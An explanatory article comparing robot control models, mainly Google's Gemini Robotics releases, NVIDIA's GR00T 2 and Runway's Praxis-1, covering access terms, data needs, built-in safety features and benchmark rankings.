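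| Gemini Robotics 2 | Controls humanoids and two-armed robots | Early-access partners |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | Controls a robot from its own computer | Early-access partners |

The model that most developers could use doesn't produce movements, so they would have to connect it to a separate policy. GR00T 2 is an obvious candidate because it has an interface for outside agents. The two companies' products could work together as well as compete.

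Robot makers are also working with both NVIDIA and Google. Google showed On-Device 2 on a robot from Dexmate, one of NVIDIA's partners at CoRL. It also thanked Agile Robots, which launched the Agile ONE SN humanoid with NVIDIA in October. A robot maker gains by supporting several models because its customers can pick whichever works best.

On-Device 2 needs a few hours of data for a new two-armed robot, typically fewer than 200 examples. A laboratory could compare it fairly with GR00T 2 by using the same new robot and the same 200 recordings for both models, but would need early access to On-Device 2 from Google.

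Google also provides safety features with its models. ER 2 can detect nearby people and stop the robot if they come too close, and Google tests whether the model refuses unsafe actions and requests help when it is unsure. A company that downloads an open policy has to arrange such protections itself. Even with Google's features, factories usually need separate safety equipment, because they can't rely on a neural network to detect every person.

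On 10 November, the day after GR00T 2 appeared, Google introduced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a successor to Gemini Robotics 2 that it calls its most capable VLA (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). According to InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026), the model is meant to learn faster and work more safely and reliably in unstructured places. If Google distributes it as it did Gemini Robotics 2, most companies won't be able to test those improvements themselves at first.

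Runway, known for video generation, has gone further than either and already released the weights of its world action model, Praxis-1, according to Rob. Praxis-1 also ranks above FLUX 3 Action and DreamZero on RoboLab. So in early December it was a more practical choice than GR00T 2 for a laboratory that wanted to start at once, as long as Runway's licence allowed the intended use.

GR00T 2 may still be the stronger model. Liu writes that by 7 December it ranked first on RoboDojo, RoboCasa365 and G1 Factory, a test of factory work. Rob gives its RoboCasa365 result as 67.2% and also mentions 35.5% on another leaderboard, probably RoboDojo. If so, it scored about half a point below WorldScape Policy 2.5-Preview's result of 1 December, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The release date and licence terms are likely to matter more to a robot maker.
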